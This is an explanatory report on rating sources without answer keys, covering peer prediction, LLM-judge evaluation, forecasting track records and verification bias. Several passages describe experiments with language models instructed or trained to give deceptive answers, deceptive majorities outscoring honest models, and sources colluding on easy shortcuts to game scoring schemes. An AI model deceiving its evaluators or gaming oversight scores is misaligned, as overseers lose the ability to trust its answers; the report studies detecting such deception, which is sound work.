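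The scheme relies on the fact that people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. Someone who believes that Philadelphia is the capital therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, and has no reason to give another answer. If everyone answered "yes" and predicted that everyone would, the actual and predicted shares would be equal and everyone would score zero.

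The truth serum has practical drawbacks. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) object that its guarantee requires a very large number of people to answer each question. A later version works for small groups but gives the highest possible reward for blind agreement. Shnayder and colleagues add that forms for entering predictions are cumbersome and that people reason badly about probabilities.

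### The surprisingly popular answer

The same two questions can also be used to pick an answer instead of paying anyone. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. In the Philadelphia example, the average prediction for "no" is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%. The actual share is 40%, so the rule picks "no", although most people said yes.

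For this to work, the informed minority must also realize that many other people will get the capital wrong. They don't need to guess the exact share, or even to know that they are a minority. If the people who answered "yes" still predict 10% for "no", the rule succeeds whenever the informed people's average prediction for "no" is below 85%. But suppose the informed people think that everyone learns about Harrisburg at school, and predict 95%. The average prediction across everyone is then 44%, more than the actual 40%, and the rule picks "yes".

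If the method's assumptions hold, the probability that it picks the right answer approaches certainty as the crowd grows. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the method assumes people answer sincerely. The rule alone therefore does not protect against a source that wants to influence the result.

The rule did well in its first tests, which covered US state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. MIT News reported that it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that it did no better than other ways of counting votes when applied to language models.

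### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh took the route of asking many questions, which needs neither predictions nor a crowd. Their scheme rewards agreement on the same question and subtracts agreement on different questions:

1. Two sources each answer several yes-or-no questions, at least one of which they share.
2. On a shared question, both earn one point if their answers match.
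3. The program then takes the first source's answer to a second question and the other source's answer to a third. If these two answers match, both lose one point.

The questions come in random order, and the sources don't know which will bring rewards and which will bring penalties. If both sources always say yes, their answers match on the same question and on different questions, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. If A and B answer honestly, their answers match 74% of the time on the same question and half the time, by chance, on different questions, so they average 0.74 − 0.5 = 0.24.

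The subtraction also removes the incentive to hide an unusual conclusion, and the designer doesn't need to know any of the probabilities involved. In the earlier example, a source thinks a claim is false when 90% of claims are true. If it says "true", its answer has a 61.5% chance of matching its peer's on that claim and a 74% chance of matching the peer's on some other claim, so it loses 12.5 points per hundred claims on average. If it says "false", those chances are 38.5% and 26%, so it gains 12.5 points.

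For yes-or-no questions, the average payment is exactly half the covariance that Parisi and colleagues use to rank sources without labels. So the scheme pays sources for the same statistical pattern that the spectral methods measure and, like those methods, relies on the sources making independent errors.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and answering honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. A source that always says yes earns nothing even when its peer is honest, but unfortunately the honest peer also earns nothing from that pairing.

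Questions with more than two possible answers require another change to the scoring rule. When two people grade essays from one to five, a grade of one from the first makes both a one and a two from the second more likely. Graders could then earn more by agreeing to report a one whenever they think an essay deserves a one or a two. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave each other on 104 questions. The condition that rules out this strategy held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

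Their solution, correlated agreement, counts two answers as matching if one makes the other more likely. A one and a two then count as a match, so graders gain nothing by merging them. But the scheme sometimes can't tell similar answers apart. If "ape" and "monkey" always count as a match, a source has no reason to look closely enough to distinguish them. The designer must also know which answers go together, as *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) spells out, or estimate this from a large number of questions.

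### Peer prediction with language models

Matching answers is of little use when each answer is a page of reasoning. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, therefore have a language model do the predicting. Every round has three roles. The *source* is the participant whose answer gets the score. The *target* is another participant. The *expert* is a separate model, possibly a very small one, which estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without the source's answer and then with it. The source's score is the gain:

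score = log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, the score is ln(0.40/0.10) = 1.39. If it lowers the estimate from 10% to 5%, the score is −0.69. All participants take turns as source and target without knowing which role they have. The expert first sees each participant's answers to three earlier questions to learn how that participant tends to answer.

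With an ideal expert, the average score equals the *mutual information* between the two answers, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For A and B, it is 0.12. For two participants that always say yes, it is zero, because the expert could already predict the target's answer.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers from all participants, with honest probabilities from the experts, form an equilibrium in which participants score at least as high as in any other. The central step is showing that distorting an answer can't raise the mutual information. A participant that distorts its answer can only use the information it already has, and processing that information by a fixed rule never makes it more informative about somebody else's answer.

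The proof assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they agree beforehand on how likely every combination of answers is and differ only in what they privately learn about the question. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, since models learn from different data. Their second theorem instead assumes a large pool of participants and experts whose priors are drawn at random from one population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't establish that honesty earns the highest reward.

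### Training a model with a much smaller expert

In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, ranging from mathematics to law. They first damaged Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Then they tried to repair it without an answer key. Four copies of Llama, one of which was instructed to deceive, answered the questions, and an expert with only 135 million parameters supplied the probabilities. The researchers then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the damaged model to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score.

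This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a language model to grade the answers directly, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters. That is impressive for such a small expert. But three of the four participants were honest, and the researchers collected the pairs before training began. The model therefore could not try new answers and learn which ones exploit the expert, and a guarantee against manipulation matters most when a model can do that.

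### Peer prediction against a language-model judge

Qiu and colleagues then compared the two approaches at different model sizes. The participants in each test were copies of one model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and some had instructions to give false but convincing answers. Direct grading got worse as the participants grew larger relative to the judge, and judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction scores got better at separating honest from deceptive answers as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

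Qiu and colleagues explain this with the example of a jury trial. If a juror can work out the truth alone, an informant adds little, so whether the informant is honest or lying makes little difference to the juror's prediction. A juror who can't work it out relies on the informant, so the informant's honesty makes a large difference.

This advantage applies to small experts. The next table shows how the scores correlate with whether individual answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Correlations near 1 can't be expected, because the scores are continuous and each answer is either right or wrong.

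| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, correct answers tended to get lower peer prediction scores than wrong ones. A user who has a 7-billion-parameter model for this task would therefore do better to use it for grading. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with verified answers. This is sensible, but it means the method needs some labels in practice.

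Size doesn't fully explain the results either. Across 36 pairings of an expert with one honest and one deceptive copy of a model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of the questions, depending on the pairing. The best result came from an expert larger than the participants, and the worst from a smaller one.

The theory explains little of the method's success in these two-participant tests. By Bayes' rule, P(target | source) / P(target) equals P(source | target) / P(source). When two participants serve as source and target for each other, an expert with fully consistent probabilities would therefore give both the same score, whichever one was lying. At least part of the method's success with two participants must come from inconsistencies in real experts' probabilities. These inconsistencies may be one reason weak experts often do better, and they make it hard to know whether the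 result will hold for models other than those tested, which date from 2023 and 2024.

Peer prediction differs from simply having models review each other. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six older models from OpenAI and Anthropic rank one another's anonymized answers, then combined the rankings with voting rules. The combined rankings matched human preferences better than most individual models' rankings did, but the models favored their own answers. Such a scheme does not make honest ranking a model's best strategy for winning.

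### Other equilibria

An honest equilibrium doesn't guarantee honest sources, because they may settle into a different equilibrium. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, sources that always say yes earn zero. A source that starts to work while the others don't also earns zero, and it spends effort, so no source can do better by changing alone.

The proponents reply that sources have good reason to prefer the honest equilibrium, because it pays the most. Shnayder and colleagues cite simulations of agents that learn from experience, in which honesty was much more stable under schemes where it pays best. They also cite experiments with people, which had mixed results on whether uninformative equilibria are a problem in practice.

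Dasgupta and Ghosh's stronger reply is that honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance that a source's peer is a trusted one, which works honestly and is right more than half the time. The scheme doesn't need to know which peers are trusted, but the payments needed depend on how common they are. If A is paired with a trusted peer as accurate as B on one question in ten, and all the other peers always say yes, A's honest work earns 0.024 per question instead of 0.24. The payments would have to be ten times as large to cover the same effort.

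If all sources swap "true" and "false", they score exactly as well as if they had all answered honestly. Shnayder and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the sources would have to coordinate the swap and would not score any higher for it.

### Collusion and easier things to agree on

Sources can earn more than they would by answering honestly if they find something easier to agree on than the truth. Suppose two graders are asked to judge whether essays are good, but instead mark every long essay "good" and every short one "bad". If half the essays are long, the graders agree on every shared essay and on half of the others, and earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is twice what A and B earn by careful work. The subtraction doesn't prevent this, because the graders' answers vary from essay to essay.

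Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call it pervasive. They reply that nobody gains from such a shortcut if the intended judgment scores higher than any alternative could. That condition may hold for easy questions with reliable sources, but on hard questions, where a user most needs help, honest sources agree less and the shortcut becomes more attractive.

Language models might find shortcuts without communicating. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested models on random strings, which have no correct answers, the most similar pairs reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. If the models chose all four letters equally often, these pairs would earn 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.26 under the subtraction scheme.

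Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown suggested in 2016 that the user should instead check a random fraction of the answers against the truth. Sources would then have no reason to coordinate on anything but the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh had argued that this wastes much effort at the scale needed to motivate everyone. The choice depends largely on how much work each check takes. A user who can verify some answers can protect against collusion in a way that peer comparison can't.

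Qiu and colleagues proved their theorems only for a participant that deceives alone, so they tested groups of four with one, two or three deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four deceived, and results were mixed when three did.

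They also compared the scores a single participant would get for honest and deceptive answers. With the small expert, honesty scored higher on average whatever the others did. This is the comparison that matters for a model learning from its own rewards. A user deciding which of four models to believe needs to compare models within the same group, and a deceptive majority can distort that comparison.

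### When a shared mistake earns the highest score

Sources can also be perfectly honest and still earn more for being wrong together. Take again the case where A is right 90% of the time and B and C always give the same answers, right 70% of the time, now because of a shared misconception. Half the claims are true, and each source gets its average score from the two pairings it takes part in:

| Source | Accuracy | Agreement minus chance agreement | Gain in log-probability, ideal expert |
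|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| B | 70% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| C | 70% | 0.33 | 0.37 |

A, the best source, comes last under both rules even though every source is honest. The theorems still hold because they only compare the scores one source would get from different strategies. They don't guarantee that a more accurate source will outscore a less accurate one.

Peer prediction can be defended on the grounds that it aims to elicit honest answers rather than true ones. Miller and colleagues' method and the truth serum suit questions such as whether people enjoyed a restaurant, where there may be no correct answer and the user wants sincere opinions. This defense is fair, but accepting it means giving up on using the scores to rank sources by accuracy.

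Qiu and colleagues' more ambitious reply is that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so an informed answer should help the expert predict uninformed ones. This is most plausible for long answers like those in their experiments, which typically ran to 300 to 1,000 words. Unlike A's one-word "true" or "false", such answers can mention a common mistake on the way to the right conclusion.

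Further experiments tested whether the scores merely reward resemblance to an honest majority. They mixed models from different families, balanced the numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and included a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead people. In each case, small experts picked out deception better as the size gap grew. This is good evidence that the scores detect more than similar wording. But the experiments concern models that give false answers on purpose or because of their training, while their peers try to answer correctly. They don't cover a false belief that all the honest participants share.

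The results by subject suggest that such mistakes may matter. In mathematics, physics and biology, the correlation between a model's average peer prediction score and its accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.82. In the humanities it was 0.02, and in general knowledge it was −0.56, so the more accurate models tended to score lower. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this is because participants' priors differ less in the sciences. Popular misconceptions in general knowledge would produce the same pattern, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

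## Building a track record from later outcomes

A track record compares a source's answers with the truth, so a source that shares a popular misconception loses marks even if its peers give it top marks. This is the main advantage over label-free methods. However, outcomes often arrive late, and it takes many of them to tell a good source from a slightly better one.

### From a count to an estimate

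Suppose someone checks 20 of a source's answers and finds 18 right. The raw rate is 90%, but luck could easily account for several points of that. Statisticians deal with this by using a beta distribution, which shows how probable each possible value of the source's reliability is. It starts from a *prior*, which describes what the user believed before seeing any results. A uniform prior treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After r right answers and w wrong ones, the distribution is Beta(r + 1, w + 1), and its average is

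estimate = (r + 1) / (r + w + 2).

For an agent that was right 18 times out of 20, this gives an estimated reliability of 19/22, or 86%, with a 95% probability that the true reliability is between 70% and 97%. For an agent that was right 180 times out of 200, the estimate is 90% and the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%.

The formula stops short records from looking too good. A source that has been right in both of its two attempts gets an estimate of 75%, below the 86% for the source with 18 out of 20. A user who knows that similar sources are usually right about 80% of the time can reflect this by replacing the 1 and 2 in the formula with, for example, 8 and 10. The source with 18 out of 20 then gets 26/30, or 87%. If a source may be lenient or strict, the user should keep separate counts for true and false claims.

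### Scoring probabilities

A forecast of an 80% chance of rain isn't simply right or wrong, so a forecaster can't be scored by counting correct answers. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives a source its best expected score when it states the probability it really believes. The most common one in forecasting research is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which can also serve as a penalty for confident errors. Lower scores are better. Some researchers double the score, which doesn't change how sources rank.

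Suppose the forecaster really believes that the chance of rain is 80%:

| Stated chance | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

When a forecast is scored by its squared error, lower scores are better, and stating a probability of p when the real belief is q raises the expected score by (p − q)². Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If the error were not squared, a forecaster who believed an event was 80% likely would expect a score of 0.32 for saying 80% and 0.20 for saying 100%, and would do better to exaggerate.

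Brier scores are hard to compare if forecasters answer different questions, because some events are much easier to predict than others. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament with 481 questions over four seasons, therefore gave people who skipped a question their group's median score. Choosing only easy questions then brought little benefit, because most other people did well on them too.

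### Updating weights after each outcome

A user with several sources can turn outcomes into voting weights. In the simplest version of the *multiplicative weights* method, every source starts with a weight of 1, and the user halves a source's weight each time it is wrong.

Suppose, as in the case where the three-source formula failed, that A is right 90% of the time and B and C are copies of each other that are right 70% of the time. At first B and C outvote A. After ten outcomes, A has typically made one mistake and the copies three each. A then has a weight of 1/2 and the copies have 1/8 each, so A outvotes them.

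The method guarantees a limit on the weighted vote's mistakes, even if the sources are neither independent nor honest. Whenever the vote is wrong, sources with at least half the total weight were wrong, and halving their weights reduces the total by at least a quarter. The total can never fall below the weight of the best source, which limits how many times this can happen. For example, if the best of three sources makes 10 mistakes, the vote can make at most 27. This limit is loose, but it holds even if the other two sources are trying to mislead the user.

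The guarantee compares the weighted vote with the best single source, but a combination of sources is sometimes more accurate than any one of them. If three independent sources are each right 80% of the time, a plain majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Halving a source's weight after each mistake soon leaves one source, usually the luckiest so far, with most of the weight, and the vote's accuracy drops to about 80%. A smaller penalty delays this.

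If the sources give probabilities, the user can multiply each source's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. This method applies Bayes' rule and heavily penalizes false confidence. For example, the earlier source that is right 60% of the time but always says it is 99% sure has its weight multiplied by 0.01 after its first mistake. After ten questions with typical results, a source that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence has about 700,000 times as much weight as the overconfident source.

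All of this depends on the user learning outcomes. If the user has to act on 100 answers before learning the first outcome, the group sides with B and C whenever they disagree with A, and it makes about 30 mistakes where A alone would have made 10.

A more general calculation also shows the effect of delay. Suppose the user follows one source at a time, chosen at random in proportion to the weights, and uses a suitably gentle penalty. Over T questions with n sources, the expected number of mistakes is at most √(T × ln(n) / 2) higher than the best source's. For three sources and 1,000 questions, the limit is 23 extra mistakes. If the outcome of each question arrives only in time for the tenth question after it, the user can keep ten separate sets of weights and use each for every tenth question. Each set learns from only 100 outcomes, so the overall limit rises to 74.

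### How many checked answers it takes

Small differences in accuracy take a long time to show. If one source is right 95% of the time and another 90%, and 20 answers from each are checked, the better source has more correct answers in only 61% of comparisons. They tie in 21%, and the worse source has more in 17%.

Statisticians usually plan for a 5% error level and 80% power. This means a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equally good sources, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. The number of checked answers needed from each source is

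n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and p̄ is their average.

| Accuracies to tell apart | Checked answers needed from each source |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 70% and 80% | 294 |
| 90% and 95% | 435 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,319 |

At one checked answer a week, it would take more than eight years to tell a source that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time. The user can get by with fewer questions by giving both sources the same ones, especially if the sources tend to make the same mistakes. If the worse source makes every mistake that the better one makes, plus some of its own, about 155 shared questions are enough. Shared errors can ruin an estimate made without known answers, but they help here because the sources then differ only on questions where the better one is right.

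### What predicts a forecaster's later accuracy

Someone who can't wait for outcomes needs to know how well other measures predict accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, tested this on 515 people from the Good Judgment Project. They split each person's questions at random into two halves and compared measures from one half with accuracy on the other. They compared measures that don't depend on the questions, such as test scores, with accuracy directly:

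| What the measure rewards | Needs outcomes? | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | Yes | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the group's consensus | No | 0.60 |
| Closeness to the consensus, first forecasts only | No | 0.52 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | No | 0.45 |
| Changing forecasts often | No | 0.32 |
| Scores on reasoning tests | No | 0.27 |
| Confident first forecasts | No | 0.15 |
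| Knowledge of politics | No | 0.10 |
| Self-rated expertise | No | 0.00 |

Past accuracy was the best guide, but closeness to the consensus was almost as good, and it can be measured long before any outcome is known. Like other uses of agreement, it works only if the group is usually right. It is also less decisive than the correlation may suggest. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite an earlier study that compared pairs of forecasters on 30 questions. The forecaster closer to the consensus was more accurate on new questions only about 65% of the time. In another study, closeness to the consensus was slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than excellent ones.

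Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise did not help predict their accuracy. Their confidence in their forecasts helped slightly, perhaps because they had to attach it to particular events. Most forecasters were fairly well calibrated, and the best stood out mainly by giving clearly different probabilities to events that happened and events that didn't.

Even a verified record predicts future performance imperfectly. In a study of the same tournament, rankings from one season to the next had correlations of only 0.37 and 0.44. For prediction-market traders, who were ranked by earnings, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18.

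### Rating AI forecasters by results

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest comparison in December. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won:

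| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the result is consistent with anything from a six-point lead for the bots to a six-point lead for the professionals. It rules out a gap as large as the one in 2025, but it doesn't show that the teams are equally good. Metaculus would need about 80 times as many questions to reliably detect a true difference of one point.

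Results were much better for separating bots from each other. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, nearly 12 points worse than the team of the top ten. Some of the best ten of 274 by results will have been merely lucky, so a fair test requires choosing the bots on one set of questions and scoring them on another. The top four individual forecasters of the summer were all human.

A forecaster can also score well by copying. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that leading models had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on its benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with that price. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored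 worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for multiple tests. A program that repeated the price would therefore have a better record on these questions than most of the field. To find out what a forecaster adds, the user has to compare its forecasts with the information it was given.

### Private experience and shared reputation

People who rely on the same sources can pool what they learn from outcomes. Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, simulated this using real answers from 376 people, who had each judged how probable 1,200 general knowledge claims were. Each person became an agent with an urn that at first held one ticket for every agent. In every round, an agent drew a ticket from its urn and compared its answer on a random claim with the answer of the agent named on the ticket. After the simulation revealed the truth,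 the first agent added a ticket naming the other agent if that agent had the better Brier score, and otherwise added one naming itself.

In one version, agents draw only from their own urns. In a typical run of 1,000 rounds, the correlation between how often others consulted an agent and the share of claims it got right rose to about 0.81. In the other version, agents draw from a common pool of everyone's tickets, which works like a shared reputation. Averaged over 1,000 simulations, agents found the best sources faster and more accurately with the pool than with separate urns. The absolute differences were modest but very consistent.

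Pooling helps because an agent can benefit from comparisons it never made. It may also reduce how often agents consult themselves. An agent that draws its own name always ties with itself and adds another ticket for itself, so agents with private urns consult themselves more and more, whether they are good or bad. In a common pool, those tickets are mixed with everyone else's.

Douven and Kriegeskorte note that an agent may reward a peer with a ticket for doing better on one claim by luck, even if that peer is worse overall. They suggest removing peers from the urn after repeated failures.

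The evidence that agents benefited from consulting each other is weaker. In the published procedure, an agent's score for a round is the better of its own score and the other agent's, selected after the truth is known. Consulting others can therefore never lower an agent's score, and even a random choice of advisor would seem to help. The measured benefit was largest at the start, before the agents had learned much. This scoring problem doesn't affect the finding that agents came to consult accurate sources more often.

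### Correcting label-free estimates with an anchor set

A user who can't wait for outcomes can pay experts to verify a few answers now. These verified answers, called an anchor set, fix three weaknesses of label-free estimates.

Of the problems that later outcomes can resolve, the sign ambiguity takes the fewest verified answers to fix. It arises because a set of good sources and its mirror image produce the same agreement rates. If a source is right either 90% or 10% of the time, five verified answers are enough to tell which with 99% confidence. If the choice is between 60% and 40%, it takes about 65 answers for 95% confidence.

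An anchor set can also expose errors that all the judges share. If three judges score a set of essays about three points higher than experts do, the user can subtract three points from their other scores. But if the judges overrate only long essays, the anchor set must include both long and short ones, or the correction will be wrong for both. Unanimous answers are worth checking too, since about 9% of the nine-judge panel's unanimous verdicts on MNLI were wrong. Checking 50 of them would almost certainly have found at least one mistake.

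The third use is to measure a judge's error rates. Suppose a language model flags 30% of 10,000 answers as failures. People check another 300 answers, chosen at random, and find 50 failures. The judge flagged 40 of these, and also 50 of the 250 good answers. It therefore catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 20% of good answers. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge should flag a share of

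0.8 × θ + 0.2 × (1 − θ).

This equals 30% when θ is 16.7%, so the judge's own count was nearly twice as high as it should have been.

The 300 checked answers point to the same 16.7% without the judge, so the judge is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise. Whether it does depends on how the user combines the two sets of data:

| Method | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Use only the 300 checked answers | 2.2 points |
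| Correct the judge's count for its error rates, as above | 3.9 points |
| Add the average difference between people and judge to the judge's count | 2.5 points |
| Use the best mixture of the first and third methods | 1.9 points |

The second method does badly because it divides by the difference between estimated error rates, which magnifies any mistakes in the estimates. The third method is *prediction-powered inference*. Only the mixture does better than ignoring the judge, and 10,000 judgments improve it by about as much as 90 more checked answers would.

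In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) study how uncertainty about a judge's error rates affects a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. They calculate the share of answers the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit, then subtract a margin for uncertainty. In their example, the limit is 25%, at which the judge would flag 35% of answers. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the model would pass if the judge flagged less than 34.2%. Because the error rates are estimated from 300 checked answers, the threshold drops to 31.0%. The judge flags 30%, so the model passes, but it would pass more comfortably on the 300 checked answers alone. They prove that adding the judge makes the test more powerful only if the judge is good enough, and they derive the conditions for this.

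### A judge no better than the model it evaluates

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of verified answers needed by more than half, however many judgments the user collects.

The number of verified answers a judge saves depends on the correlation ρ between its scores and the true scores. Even with unlimited judgments, each verified answer is equivalent to at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) verified answers used without the judge. A judge that is no better than the model makes at least as many mistakes in judging as the model makes in answering, so ρ² is at most one half.

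Suppose a model and a judge are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and the judge's answers are used as the answer key. If they are never wrong on the same question, the judge catches every mistake the model makes but wrongly flags an equal number of right answers. Each verified answer is then worth 1.8 verified answers without the judge. That falls to 1.25 if they share half their mistakes, and the judge adds nothing if they share all of them. A judge that was wrong on only 2% of questions, and never on the same ones as the model, would raise the value to 5.4.

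In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged much weaker ones. The limit therefore matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge.

They also show that a high agreement rate is no substitute for verified answers. A judge that matches the truth 85% of the time can still score a model up to 15 points too high or too low. These errors can go in opposite directions for two models, so the judge's ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the models differ by more than 30 points. In the worst case, where every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right and some that it gets wrong, using the judge's answers as the key completely reverses the ranking.

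### Choosing and using few labels

The factor-of-two limit applies to methods that are right on average. Some newer methods accept a small bias in exchange for less random error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a plausible range. For a judge that caught 40 of 50 failures, a uniform prior gives the beta distribution Beta(41, 11), and the estimated catch rate has to stay within the middle 75% of that distribution, roughly 72% to 85%. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Estimating the rates separately for answers on which the judge was more or less confident lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were few verified answers.

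Another way to save labels is to choose carefully which answers people check. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely a judge's scores follow human ones. It draws 20 random sets of answers, measures how well the judge agrees with other language models on each, and sends people the set on which this agreement is closest to the figure for the whole collection. Across 15 datasets, the average error was 18.7% lower than with a single random set, and people rated 32.5% fewer answers for the same precision. The method works only if the judge's agreement with other models varies from set to set in roughly the same way as its agreement with people. If the models all miss something that people notice, a set that is typical by their scores might not be typical by human ones.

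*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses few labels to answer more detailed questions, such as which model is better at a particular kind of task. The method first uses many automatic ratings to estimate which skills each task needs and which each model has. It then uses a small set of human ratings to estimate how much people care about each skill. With as little as 10% of the human ratings, it recovered rankings for separate categories of tasks. It also predicted the average scores of models that no person had rated. Its standard margins of error can be too narrow because they treat the skill estimates from the first step as exact.

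Choosing queries well helps little if the method ignores the judge's bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this on finding the best items in a list with a budget of 120 queries to a Llama model. Choosing better queries alone raised the share of top items found only from 0.50 to 0.51. It helped much more when combined with a model of the judge's bias, because without one the method just estimated the wrong ranking more precisely.

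## What checking after the fact can miss

A track record covers only the answers that somebody checked, and only the conditions in which the source gave them. Even if every figure in it is correct, the user may learn little from it about the unchecked answers or about how the source will behave next.

### When people check only what the agent flags

Suppose an agent screens 1,000 items, of which 100 are bad. It flags 80, and 60 of those are bad. People check the flagged items and let the other 920 through.

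| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Good | 20 | 880 | 900 |

The checkers see only the first column, so they never record a miss. The agent therefore appears to catch every bad item, when it actually catches 60%. It also appears to get every good item wrong, because the only good items on record are its 20 false alarms. Based on that column alone, the agent could have missed anywhere from 0 to 920 bad items, so its catch rate could be anywhere from 100% down to 6%.

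Such a record can also reward an agent for flagging only the obvious cases. If there were 100 bad items and the agent flagged only the 20 most obvious, its record would be perfect even though it missed the other 80.

Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among people who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cases, or 91%.

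The correction applies the disease rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. Two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had disease, which suggests about 67 cases among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One eighth of the biopsied patients with normal scans had disease, which suggests 50 cases among all 400 with normal scans. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

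The correction assumes that people who had a biopsy resemble those with the same scan result who didn't. It also depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found two missed cases instead of five, the corrected catch rate would be 77%; with one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people with 10% verified, and found that the corrected results were about as precise as those of a fully verified study of 100.

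Checking only the cases that a test flags can miss many others, as prostate cancer screening shows. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only when a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) exceeds some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* reports a trial that also took biopsies from men below 3 ng/ml and found cancer in 17% of them. This kind of verification bias was common for a long time. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

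### When the decision prevents the outcome

Someone could still check an unflagged item later, but some decisions prevent the outcome from ever happening. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. The recorded outcomes therefore come only from people whom judges considered safe enough to release.

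*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. If an AI system would have refused a loan that a human officer approved, the repayment data showed whether the system was right. If the system would have approved a loan that the officer refused, there was no repayment to observe. The company could easily test whether the system should be stricter, but not whether it should be more generous.

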